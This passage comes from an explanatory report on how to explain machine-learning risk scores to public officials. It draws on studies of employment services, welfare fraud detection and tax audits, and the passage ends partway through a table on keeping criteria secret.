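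The study by Schmude and colleagues had no group without an explanation, and it analysed what people said rather than how accurate their estimates were. It therefore shows that people forget, but not how much of the benefit they lose as a result. The obvious remedy is to let officials keep the page in front of them, and the researchers suggest letting people review the explanation. Practice may help too. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the accuracy of people who saw warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item on the hotel reviews and 0.3 on the birds.

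These studies tested people within a single session, however, while officials would need to remember a briefing for months. In Douglas County, some caseworkers had not even read their training materials. The risk of forgetting is a good reason not to rely on a single lecture, but it matters less if officials can consult a one-page explanation whenever they see a score.

### Does an explanation create false confidence?

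The decision tree study gives good reason for this worry, because people's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed even as they made many more errors. Fribourg's caseworkers had attended information events and still found most of the nearly worthless predictions realistic. An official who wrongly believes she understands a model might override it more confidently than before, or stop questioning it.

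Explanations do not always create false confidence. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's behaviour made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted it. But if people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable, their ratings of trust may be too.

Testing officials is safer than asking them how they feel. The agency could show them old flags, ask which were mistaken, and then reveal the answers. This would directly test whether officials can predict the system's mistakes, and it would let overconfident officials discover their own errors. It would also identify officials who had not learned enough from the briefing. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, individual accuracy was still as low as 25% after the teaching.

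### Can people apply a general rule to a particular case?

This is the most serious of the three objections because a misapplied rule can leave people worse off than no rule. Stringham and colleagues broke down their results by the subject of the question.

| Subject | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
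| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions that participants had learned specifically mentioned global facts and elementary mathematics. In the last three subjects, participants seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. There were only 20 questions, so each figure depends on very few of them, but a fall from 64% to 12% is too large to dismiss. An official who learned that flags on people who have moved are unreliable might make the same mistake by dismissing the 400 flags that inconsistent income records had caused.

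An agency can reduce this risk by choosing rules that officials can recognise from the file and by giving examples of cases where a rule does not apply. Software can also do part of the matching, as it did for the woodpeckers. It could mark every flag that would disappear if the claimant had not moved, and the official would find out whether the move was innocent. The briefing would explain what the mark means and how often marked flags are wrong. The mark is itself a small case explanation, so general and case explanations may work better together than alone.

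### How few of these people were officials

Public officials made up a small part of the participants.

| Study | Participants | Recruited as officials | When the explanation came | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stringham and colleagues | 20 | 0 | Before the second round | Prediction |
| Cabrera and colleagues | 225 | 0 | With the affected items | Decisions |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | 50 | 0 | With each case | Understanding |
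| Zytek and colleagues | 25 | 13 | With each case | Opinions of the explanations |
| Schmude and colleagues | 30 | 5 | Before the tasks | Understanding |

Of these 350 people, 18 were officials or did similar work. Only the five in the Austrian study received a general explanation beforehand, and nobody measured whether it improved their decisions. Some of the five worked for organisations similar to the employment service rather than for the service itself.

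This is typical of research on how people use models. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sorts 18 studies by type of participant, and 16 of them used crowd workers. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments published mostly between 2018 and 2021. The tasks it lists under law and civic life are all predictions about defendants, such as whether someone will reoffend, except one that concerns child maltreatment.

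Results from crowd workers may not apply to officials, who seem less inclined to rely on a system's advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, crowd workers followed wrong suggestions from an AI system more often than tutors did. In the *Sibyl* study, 12 data and social scientists with no experience of child welfare also tried the screens. They said they had used the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners.

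An explanation that reduces excessive trust would therefore help child welfare screeners less, because they often set the score aside. Their decisions would have to improve mainly through following the score in cases where it is better than their own judgment. The closest evidence comes from Cabrera and colleagues, who suggest that people rely more on a model for ordinary cases once they know where it fails. That seems plausible, because if the errors are confined to known groups, the model's other answers look safer. But in their experiment, people who saw descriptions of the model's failures were not significantly more accurate on ordinary items than people who saw the model alone.

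Officials may also benefit more than crowd workers in some jobs, because a warning helps most when the recipient can do better than the model in the cases it handles badly. Most crowd workers could not do this when judging fake reviews, but a benefits official who can open the file and see why someone moved probably could.

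## Do explanations of individual scores work better?

An agency can explain each score when the official opens the case, rather than relying on a briefing. The explanation is usually a short list of the facts that raised or lowered the score. Officials then don't have to remember a general rule and apply it to the file. They also seem to like such lists, as Colorado's child welfare screeners did in the *Sibyl* study. According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, one of the researchers in that study concluded that experts like the screeners want to know why a model's prediction differs from their intuition, and not necessarily how the model works. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk*, a paper on long-term unemployment in Portugal, found that caseworkers may not understand even simple models, and proposed using a more accurate model and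 explaining each of its scores.

Results were less encouraging in a field experiment in a public employment service, where case explanations made little difference to the quality of decisions overall and may have made some worse. Case explanations have a clearer advantage when somebody wants to challenge a decision, but only if they contain the right information.

### How SHAP values add up to a score

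The experiment used SHAP values as explanations, which divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among her features. Suppose a model predicts long-term unemployment from only two facts about a jobseeker, that she has a degree and that she is over 55.

| Facts filled in | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Degree | 45% |
| Over 55 | 60% |
| Both | 75% |

If we fill in the degree first, it adds 5 points. If we fill in her age first, the degree then adds 15. The SHAP value of the degree is the average of the two, 10 points. Her age adds either 20 or 30 points, so its SHAP value is 25. Together with the starting point they give her score:

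40 + 10 + 25 = 75

The starting point of 40 is easy to overlook. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that the starting point is an average over everybody in the data and may not match any person an official could imagine. Here, "+25 for age" compares the woman with that average, not with a younger woman who is otherwise like her. The prediction for a younger graduate might be well below 50%.

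Overlapping features can make each other look less important here too. If the model also used the number of years since a person's first job, the 25 points for age might split into 12 for one feature and 13 for the other, and age could drop off a list of the most important factors. If a screen shows only the top few factors, their numbers also no longer add up to the score.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

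Like the Austrian coefficients, the 10 points for the degree describe the model. They do not mean that a degree makes it harder to find work. Suppose 100 graduates and 100 otherwise similar non-graduates lose their jobs.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lose their jobs | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight into another job | 60 | 20 |
| Register as unemployed | 40 | 80 |
| Become long-term unemployed | 20 | 32 |
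| Long-term unemployed, as a share of all who lost their jobs | 20% | 32% |
| Long-term unemployed, as a share of those who registered | 50% | 40% |

In this example, a degree protects people from long-term unemployment. But the employment service has data only on people who register, and the graduates among them are those who did not find a job at once. A model trained on these data will correctly give registered graduates a higher risk.

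Suppose that graduates who lose a job usually find work easily, but the graduates who come to a counsellor do not. If the counsellor expects them to find work easily and her screen lists a degree among the reasons for a high risk, she may conclude that the model is obviously wrong. Counsellors in the experiment faced this kind of conflict, though nobody has established why the model associated college education with higher risk.

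### An experiment with 156 counsellors

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in the public employment service of an EU country, probably Portugal, since the screens were in Portuguese. Counsellors there must assess each newly registered person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more. The researchers trained a model on 95 features and introduced it in six job centres. They randomly chose three centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive SHAP values as explanations. The 77 counsellors in the other three saw the model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high, but no explanation.

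For a high rating, the explanation listed the six features that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three of each. A counsellor with a high-risk client therefore saw six reasons for the rating and none against it. Counsellors then kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on which clients had become long-term unemployed.

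Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiment in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*. They found that the explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. In two later papers, researchers looked for cases where the effect was larger.

### Familiar reasons and confidence

In their 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues asked whether counsellors became more confident when an explanation named causes they already believed in. Nobody had asked the counsellors what they believed, so the researchers inferred it from the features that best predicted counsellors' final assessments. They found seven, including age, an earlier spell of long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They also looked for features that tended to make counsellors raise or lower the model's rating.

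The table shows average confidence, calculated from their regression results. "Familiar" features are those the researchers linked to the kind of assessment in that row. In centres without explanations, the features are those the screen would have listed.

| Assessments | Familiar features on the list | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
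| All | Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |
| Counsellor raised the risk | None | 3.81 | 3.73 | −0.09 |
| Counsellor raised the risk | Two or more | 3.61 | 3.79 | +0.18 |
| Counsellor lowered the risk | None | 3.79 | 3.66 | −0.13 |
| Counsellor lowered the risk | Two or more | 3.78 | 3.76 | −0.02 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that familiar explanations raised counsellors' confidence relative to unfamiliar ones, and describe this as confirmation bias. Across all assessments, most of the gap arose because unfamiliar explanations lowered confidence, while familiar ones barely raised it. Confidence increased noticeably only when counsellors had raised the risk and saw features that usually led them to raise it.

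For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people working on public-sector models in five countries. One interviewee, who led analytics at a tax agency, similarly said that people tend to lose faith in a model that lacks their preferred risk indicators, even before they look at its results.

Less confidence can be reasonable, since a counsellor who sees six unexpected reasons for a rating may be right to hesitate. The 2022 paper raises the concern that a counsellor could treat two people with the same risk differently because the reasons for one person's score happen to fit the counsellor's beliefs. The paper did not measure whether this happened.

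### When the explanation contradicted the counsellor

The second paper, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), measured accuracy. It also compared the features the model associated with high risk with those that led counsellors in the control group to change its rating. The two conflicted on one feature, college education. The model associated it with higher risk, but counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people who had it.

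The researchers then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. Final assessments were less accurate in the centres with explanations than in those without, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six main factors and by about 14 points when it was.

Most of the extra damage occurred when counsellors overrode the model. Overrides were about 19 points less accurate with explanations than without when college education was on the list, and about 2 points more accurate when it was not. Counsellors who overrode the model after seeing college education on the list were also less confident, while those who kept the high rating were more confident.

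Wan and colleagues suggest that the list made the disagreement stand out, so counsellors concentrated on the degree and neglected other facts about the person. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record what counsellors looked at or thought about. The list may also have changed which cases they overrode, and that change could itself have made overrides less accurate.

### How strong is this evidence?

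The study is unusually relevant because real counsellors assessed real jobseekers and the researchers checked the outcomes. Its main weakness is that six job centres were randomly assigned, rather than thousands of separate cases. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual assignment gave the largest difference of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20, or one in ten counting extreme differences in either direction. The 2022 paper's significance test reshuffled individual observations rather than centres, and the 2024 paper's small standard errors also seem to treat cases as independent. Both methods probably make the results look more certain than they are.

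Wan and colleagues reply that a fixed difference between centres cannot explain why the effect on confidence was larger when the contrast in familiar features was larger. That rules out some other causes, such as counsellors in one group of centres being more confident, but not differences in the clients. If graduates near the treated centres had been unusually likely or unlikely to find work, counsellors there could have had a different error rate for graduates even if they had seen no explanations. The pandemic began halfway through the trial and may have affected local labour markets differently.

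The inferred beliefs are also uncertain, because counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's rating. Five of the seven features that supposedly represent their beliefs are also among the nine that the 2024 paper lists as driving the model's predictions, so some of the "familiar" explanations may just have been typical ones. The conflict concerned only college education, so the result could reflect something particular to graduates.

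The experiment therefore gives no sign that case explanations improved decisions on average, but it gives suggestive evidence that they can do harm when they contradict a strong belief, at least if nobody explains why the model disagrees. According to the 2024 paper, such a conflict could still improve decisions elsewhere if officials' beliefs contain useful information that the model lacks.

### Ten factors for the caseworker, four for the jobseeker

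Sweden's public employment service has used case explanations nationally. Its tool helps to decide who joins a programme called Prepare and Match. Caseworkers' changes to the tool's recommendations in 2022 did not raise employment. A neural network, a type of model too complex for anyone to read directly, estimates a jobseeker's chance of having a job in six months. The system combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and places them in one of three groups: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

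Caseworkers see the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers get a letter that names the top four, such as "your city of residence", but doesn't give their values or show whether they helped or hurt. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) draws on the agency's documents and interviews with 15 of its managers, strategists and caseworkers. Some interviewees called the tool a black box. In another study that the paper cites, a caseworker said it was sometimes impossible to tell what had decided the outcome.

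A method called LIME produces most of the ranking. It makes small changes to a person's data, measures how the neural network's predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Berman and colleagues object that LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and that the simple model may not match the neural network.

The agency's own choices cause more obvious errors. Its software always puts length of unemployment first, even though the letter says the factors apply "in your case". For people who have been out of work for a long time, the estimated job chance probably matters more.

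The remaining factors explain the job chance but not the decision. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the wording of the letters, gives the example of a 50-year-old with a 40% job chance who has been unemployed for two weeks. His age lowers his chance considerably, but the system rates him as too near to the job market to need the programme because he lost his job so recently. The letter would list his age as a reason for this rating, even though his age counted against it.

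The letter also leaves out the cutoffs between the groups, which the agency adjusts to fit its budget and targets for the number of participants. A person can lose a place because a cutoff moved, yet receive a letter that mentions only her own circumstances. Near the cutoffs, the agency sometimes reverses the outcome at random to study the programme's effects. If people whose outcomes were reversed get the standard letter, they receive reasons for a result that was due to chance.

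### Would a better list have been enough?

The agency could easily correct some of these faults by stating each factor's value and direction, no longer putting one factor first, and mentioning the cutoffs. The Swedish experience is therefore evidence against these particular explanations rather than against case explanations in general. The researchers also judged how well jobseekers would understand the letters by analysing the text, not by asking any jobseekers.

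But caseworkers lacked general information too. The agency told them neither a person's chance of finding a job nor how accurate the tool was. By the agency's measure, the tool was right about whether people needed support in 68% of past cases, but in only 56% of cases involving young people. Saying everybody needed support would have been right 82% of the time, though the agency could not have afforded to support everybody. Caseworkers cannot work out any of this from a list of ten factors.

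The agency wrote an internal document with general examples of how the model works. One example is that the model places people with less education somewhat further from the job market. Berman and colleagues take the document's existence as a sign that the lists had not satisfied caseworkers. Its statements are easy to understand, but they may be false for some jobseekers because a neural network can treat the same feature differently in different people.

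Berman and colleagues would prefer a model that people can read. In their invented example, a jobseeker scores 4 for need for support on a scale from 0 to 10, and the programme is open to people who score between 3 and 7. Good local job prospects subtract 3 points, a long history of unemployment adds 5, and looking for part-time work adds 2. The jobseeker can see which factors counted, by how much, and how far her score is from the cutoffs. These points come directly from the model, so no second method has to estimate them.

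This need not reduce accuracy much. The agency had tested a simple linear model that was right 66% of the time and a slightly more elaborate one that was right 74% of the time. Both predicted the length of unemployment rather than the chance of a job in six months, so they are only roughly comparable with the 68% figure. Still, the comparison fits the small gap that Räz found between readable and complex models in Switzerland.

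### Can officials use these explanations to justify decisions?

A tax agency in the study by Veale and colleagues urgently needed to explain individual cases. Its new model correctly flagged deductions that the law did not allow but that the agency had often accepted in earlier years. Many taxpayers called to complain, so the agency built a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation of each caller's case.

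This is a sensible use, because the caller wants to know about her own tax return and the operator has to answer straight away. It is also an easy case. The law did not allow the deduction, so the system presumably flagged it for much the same reason that it was legally refused. Veale and colleagues could not tell whether the system used machine learning or hand-written rules, and they report no data on whether callers accepted the explanations.

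A fraud score is harder to turn into a justification. In 2024, researchers published a test of several explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on a prototype fraud detector they had developed with the tax authority of Buenos Aires. They found that the explanations did not adequately meet the legal requirement that a tax authority state the facts and law behind its decision. SHAP, for example, could show which facts had affected a prediction most, but not how those facts, combined with the law and background knowledge, supported a conclusion about the taxpayer.

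The data limited what any method could explain. They covered 6,465 cases but only nine yes-or-no facts about each, two of which were the same for everyone. Most cases either exactly duplicated another case or differed from one only in whether the taxpayer had committed fraud. If two taxpayers have identical entries and only one committed fraud, the model must give them the same score, and no explanation of that score can show how they differ. About half the cases had missing entries, which the researchers coded as a separate value that the model could use. A gap in the authority's records could therefore, in principle, appear in an explanation as a reason for suspicion.

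The prototype was not in use, and experts assessed it rather than taxpayers or officials. The researchers still consider explanations necessary, since an official who knows nothing about why the system flagged someone can only repeat its result. But explaining the score is at most the start of a justification, because the official also has to establish the facts and connect them to the law.

A letter from Sweden's social insurance agency, which Berman and colleagues quote for comparison, does this without a model. It tells a recipient that his sickness benefit will fall from a half to a quarter because he has worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half time. He can dispute the hours or argue that they don't reflect his capacity for work. He can also infer that working no more than 20 hours would have left his benefit unchanged.

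### General and case explanations compared

| | General explanation | Case explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Staff time for training, repeated when the model changes | Software, plus reading time for every case |
| **Timing** | Before officials see any scores | Only once the score exists |
| **Anchoring** | May lead officials to look for the model's main features in every file | May fix attention on a few facts about this person |
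| **Appeals** | Shows the cutoffs and how often the system is wrong | Shows which facts about the person counted |

It is not clear which type of explanation takes less of officials' time overall. A two-hour briefing for 20 officials at the invented benefit agency takes 40 hours of their time. If the agency explains all 4,000 flags and each explanation takes a minute to read, officials spend about 67 hours a year reading them. The explanations are worth that time if they shorten the checks, for instance because the official can see which document to ask for.

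Timing affects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information received. An official who sees a score and six reasons for it before she opens the file may interpret everything else to fit them. An agency can reduce this risk by asking her to record a first view before it shows her the explanation, although she may then dismiss any reasons that contradict her view, as the Colorado teams did with unwelcome scores. A more balanced list of reasons would also help. For example, the explanations in the experiment could have included the main reasons against a high rating as well as those for it.

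General explanations can anchor officials too. The tax analytics lead interviewed by Veale and colleagues worried that auditors who knew the model's variables and weights would investigate according to their idea of the model rather than its results. The agency therefore told auditors what the model was built to predict, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which businesses it covered. It gave them no individual risk indicators. This protects auditors' independence, but leaves them unable to recognise a flag caused by something harmless, such as a change of address.

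Case explanations are more useful for appeals, because an appeal concerns one person. She needs to know which facts the agency used, so that she can correct any errors, and what would have changed the result. She also needs some general information. Berman and colleagues compare two long-term unemployed people whose chances of finding work are 5% and 45%. The Swedish tool would rate both as too far from the job market, but the second is close to the cutoff and has a much better reason to object. The second person can know this only if the agency tells her her figure and the cutoff.

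### Should the general explanation come first?

An official who knows how a model behaves should be better at reading an explanation of a single score. She needs to know what average the listed contributions are measured from, that they describe the model rather than the causes of unemployment, and whether the list leaves out facts that point the other way.

A general explanation could also prevent some of the harm in the counsellor experiment. The employment service could tell its counsellors in advance that registered graduates stay unemployed more often than other registered jobseekers, show them the figures, and explain that many graduates find work before they register. "College education" on a list of risk factors would then look less like a mistake. A counsellor could still override the score for a graduate with good prospects, but she would do so because of something she knows about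 that person.

Both papers on the experiment recommend steps in this direction. The 2022 paper suggests training officials in the general principles and shortcomings of an algorithm, and discouraging them from reading explanations as accounts of real causes. The 2024 paper recommends teaching officials how the model was trained and why it links certain features to risk. It also recommends giving them feedback on where they and the model went wrong, which the counsellors in the experiment did not get.

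The experiment did not test these recommendations. Counsellors in both groups had attended a face-to-face briefing on the system, with a presentation and time for questions, so the experiment measured what explaining each score added to the briefing. The harm with college education, if it was real, occurred despite the briefing. But the briefing probably did not cover why graduates had a higher risk, since the 2024 paper recommends telling counsellors this.

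No published trial with officials seems to have varied the general explanation and the case explanation separately. Without such a trial, we cannot tell whether a general explanation makes case explanations safer, makes them unnecessary, or only makes officials more confident when they read them.

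## Where do explanations fit in automated selection and decision pipelines?

By the time an official gets a briefing or an explanation of a single score, she already has a flagged case in front of her, and analysts, managers and software have made several choices about it that she can't reverse. Some of the analysts and managers also need to understand the model, but they need to know different things about it than she does.

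### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman who claims a benefit from the invented agency moves into sheltered housing in March. Her payments are correct. In April the agency compares its claims with the population register and finds her new address, but the register doesn't record why she moved. The model estimates a 19% risk that her claim is wrong. A manager has staff for 4,000 checks, which puts this year's cutoff at 17%, so the agency flags her. With staff for 3,000 checks, the cutoff might have been 20%, and the agency wouldn't have flagged her.

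A woman's file waits six weeks before a team leader assigns it to an official, who asks for proof of rent. She sends the wrong document, the official suspends her payments, and a reviewer restores them on appeal. The agency then records the claim as correct and uses the record to train next year's model.

| Stage | Who has discretion | What they need explained | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data matching | Analysts who define a match | Which records are missing or out of date, and for whom | Before they link the files |
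| Scoring | Designers and policy staff | What the model predicts and which facts drive the score | Before the agency adopts the model |
| Threshold | The manager who sets the number of checks | How many wrong and correct claims each cutoff would flag | Before each round |
| Queue | The team leader who orders, assigns or removes cases | Which flags are least reliable, and whom the agency checked recently | When the list arrives |
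| Investigation | The official | How the model behaves and where it errs, then what caused this flag | In a briefing, then with the file |
| Decision | The official or a colleague | Why a flag is not evidence | Before she suspends or changes a payment |
| Appeal | The reviewer | Which model, cutoff and facts the agency used at the time | When the appeal arrives |
| Retraining | Data scientists | Why officials closed cases, and which claims nobody checked | Before they train the next model |

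Several of these people could have prevented the woman's suspension. An analyst could have added the type of housing to the data. The manager could have required a second warning sign before flagging anyone who had moved. The team leader could have sent her a short query instead of opening an investigation. Any of these steps would have worked even if the official had forgotten her briefing, so an agency that knows about a common mistake should first try to correct it before the case reaches the official.

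### What explanations could not fix in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which recipients of social assistance to re-examine. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the whole process from public documents. Consultants interviewed recipients and recorded the data. A research team ran the model, which had 315 features, and a monitoring team selected people from its results. A separate team then re-examined them. The model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city stopped using it in 2021.

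The paper identifies five hazards and asks whether even ideal explanation methods could reduce them.

| Hazard | Could explanation methods help? |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased data | Not enough. People must judge whether a feature is appropriate. |
| Staff misread the results | Yes |
| Nobody tells recipients that a model selected them | No. The city has to change its procedures. |
| Complaints come late or not at all | Yes, if the explanation shows people what they could change |
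| The model keeps selecting people whom the city has already cleared | No. The city needs a limit on repeat checks. |

The last hazard arises because a person's data may hardly change from one year to the next, so the model selects her again. An explanation would show officials why the model selected her again but would not prevent it.

The two hazards that explanations could reduce are also hard to address. With 315 features there are 49,455 possible pairs, so staff could examine only a few of the combinations that might disadvantage a group. Buszydlik and colleagues also tried an algorithm that looks for changes to a person's data that would have produced a different result. Some of its answers required changes to as many as 70 features, too many to help a recipient who wants to complain.

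The hazards are hypothetical, and the analysis relies on documents rather than staff interviews and considers only technical explanation methods. It is unclear whether Rotterdam's investigators knew how the city had selected their cases. The paper treats this as a matter of organisation, but a briefing would normally begin with it. An investigator who knows that a case came from a model rather than a neighbour's tip can better judge how much suspicion is reasonable. A briefing could therefore do somewhat more than the paper's count of two suggests.

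### The claims no official sees

Caseworkers cannot catch the 4,000 wrong claims that the hypothetical agency never flags, however well they are briefed. The manager who sets the cutoff and the designers who choose the data could reduce that number, so they most need an estimate of what the model misses.

Some missed claims hurt the claimant rather than the agency. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary committee report, mistakes by UK authorities led to £1.2 billion in benefit underpayments in 2024–25. A model designed to detect only overpayments would not flag these underpaid claimants.

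People with few records are especially easy to miss. Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) describes how Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should get emergency payments during the pandemic. In the rural programme, this identified 47% of poor people, compared with 33% when the government selected whole areas. But the programme required a phone, and a more accurate model wouldn't have helped the 15% of people who lived in households without one. In Bangladesh, phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, while a survey of housing, education and possessions identified 52%.

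A fraud model can ignore missing records or count them as a warning sign. The first approach may let people who work informally escape checks, while the second may flag them because the agency knows little about them. Officials should know which approach the model uses so that they can tell whether an empty field contributed to a flag.

### How checked claims shape the next model

An agency learns whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checks it. A new model trained on checked claims therefore learns from cases that the old model or the agency's officials selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

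Suppose self-employed people file 10,000 of the invented agency's claims, 1,000 of these claims are wrong, and the model flags none of the 10,000. The agency doesn't check these claims, so it records no errors among them. The next model will have no examples from which to learn that one in ten is wrong, twice the average for all claims. If officials instead concentrate their checks on one group, that group can be overrepresented in the records of detected errors. Rotterdam's training data came partly from cases that experts had selected, and Buszydlik and colleagues think this probably contributed to the model's bias against vulnerable groups.

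Overrides also affect the data used to train the next model. If officials dismiss the 800 flags on innocent address changes and the software records all 800 claims as correct, the 40 that were wrong will be mislabelled. The form should therefore distinguish "checked and correct" from "dismissed without a check", and officials need to know why the difference matters, which few briefings on a model's features would explain.

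Random checks are the simplest remedy. Suppose the agency uses 200 of its 4,000 checks on claims drawn at random from the 96,000 it did not flag. About 4% of those claims are wrong, so it should find about eight errors. If it skips the 200 flagged claims with the lowest scores to make room, and 15% of those are wrong, it misses about 30 errors. The agency would therefore detect about 22 fewer errors a year.

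In return, it gets its first estimate of how many errors it misses. With eight errors in 200 checks, the number missed could plausibly be from about 2,000 to 7,400. After five years and 1,000 checks, the range would narrow to about 3,000 to 5,400, if the claims had not changed much. The checks would also start to reveal errors in groups the model does not flag, though 200 checks a year would include only about 20 self-employed people.

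Random checks complicate explanation slightly, because an official who knows that a claim was chosen by chance may examine it less carefully than a flagged one. That would make the model look better than it is. The agency could tell officials beforehand that some files are chosen at random, and reveal which ones only after they have recorded a result.

### Late audits in Italy

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, studied the problem without random audits, using about 19 million Italian tax returns from sole proprietors and almost 258,000 audits. Tax officials had chosen those audits, so the outcomes covered only the kinds of return that officials picked. However, the Italian tax agency has five years to audit a return, and some audits take place only in the fourth or fifth year. A return doesn't change after the taxpayer files it, so a late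 audit shows roughly what the agency would have found if it had audited the return earlier.

The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the audited taxpayers and used the rest to simulate a different selection. They removed the 10% of early audits with the lowest predicted evasion and replaced them with the same number of late audits with the highest predictions. Detected evasion rose by 39%, and the amount taxpayers paid back on time by 29%. Removing the worst 10% without replacing them would have lost only 3.1% of the detected evasion, so officials had evidently audited many cases that yielded little.

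The 39% gain in detection comes from a simulation on past records. The agency eventually audited the replacement returns anyway, so it would achieve this gain in practice only if it could find equally rewarding returns among those it now ignores. Battaglini and colleagues argue that officials are unlikely to postpone promising audits on purpose, and they found that late audits were not fundamentally different from others. But officials chose the late audits too, and the agency audits only about 2% of these returns. The simulation therefore reveals little about the returns that officials would never have picked. Random audits would also cover those returns.

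In a more cautious calculation, replacing the worst 10% with audits of average yield increases detected evasion by 6.5%. This figure seems a safer guide to what an agency could expect at first. The larger figure is still good evidence that human selection could have been improved, unlike in Senegal, where inspectors chose better than a score did.

The model explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion. It ranked groups of returns well but predicted poorly for any one taxpayer. An auditor who receives one of its selections should know both facts, because if she knew only the simulated gain, she would probably trust the individual prediction too much.

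### Is selection a decision?

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, can reveal that a claimant gets too much or too little, or that there may be fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*).

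IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to the department, the model helps officials prioritise claims and a member of staff always decides what happens to a selected case. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

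In July 2025 a minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), that the department was running only one machine learning model at scale. The model looks for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit. Over three years, staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million, according to a letter to MPs quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The number of rejections doesn't show how reliable the flags were, because it leaves out flagged requests that staff approved.

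The department is right that selecting a claim doesn't change anyone's entitlement. It makes the same point about another new measure, under which banks flag accounts that may break benefit rules. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that such a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

But selection can have consequences before anyone decides about entitlement. According to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at the University of York, reported in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, people under review have 14 days to send evidence, sometimes from years earlier, or risk losing the benefit. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department used to pause claims during fraud checks but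 stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians. Stopping a claimant's money during a check does much the same harm whether the agency calls it a decision or a pause.

The Lab found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five people are reviewed even though their payments are right. This figure describes the review programme as a whole and isn't a result of the new model. It can even support the department's case, because if a better model raised the share to 30%, the department could find as many errors with 70 reviews as it now finds with 100.

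Selection determines who has to prove their entitlement, even if it does not settle the entitlement itself. European courts may count a score as a decision when the person who receives it relies on it heavily, though UK law uses a different test. The department's assurance covers only the result of a review, not the choice to hold one. If a caseworker could cancel a review when the reason for it was plainly harmless, she would have discretion where most of the needless burden arises, but she could use it only if someone had told her what triggers selection.

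Claimants may not find out about automated selection either. In a February 2026 reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that the department tells people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. If selection does not count as a decision, the department could argue that this statement doesn't cover it.

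### Should the criteria stay secret?

The department says that some of the model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system. This concern is reasonable, since a dishonest claimant who knew that a recent move raised her score might delay reporting one. Devpolicy Blog also argues that the way governments assess eligibility can change behaviour, and reports that employment in Indonesia fell by about 2% in the first year after some large cash transfer programmes. That result concerns work, not fraud, so it only indirectly supports secrecy about audits.

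Critics object that the department withholds too much. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that the head of the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, disputed the claim that data on how automation affects honest claimants would help fraudsters. Reports of bias are a good reason to want those data. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* says the advances model discriminated against older people, disabled people and some nationalities. At an earlier hearing, reported in Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*, officials admitted that the AI system for Targeted Case Reviews was also biased and said it was still at an early stage of learning.

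Both sides have a point because "the criteria" can mean very different kinds of information. The table applies the distinction to the invented agency.

| Information | Would it help someone cheat? | Would it help an official? |
|---|---|---|
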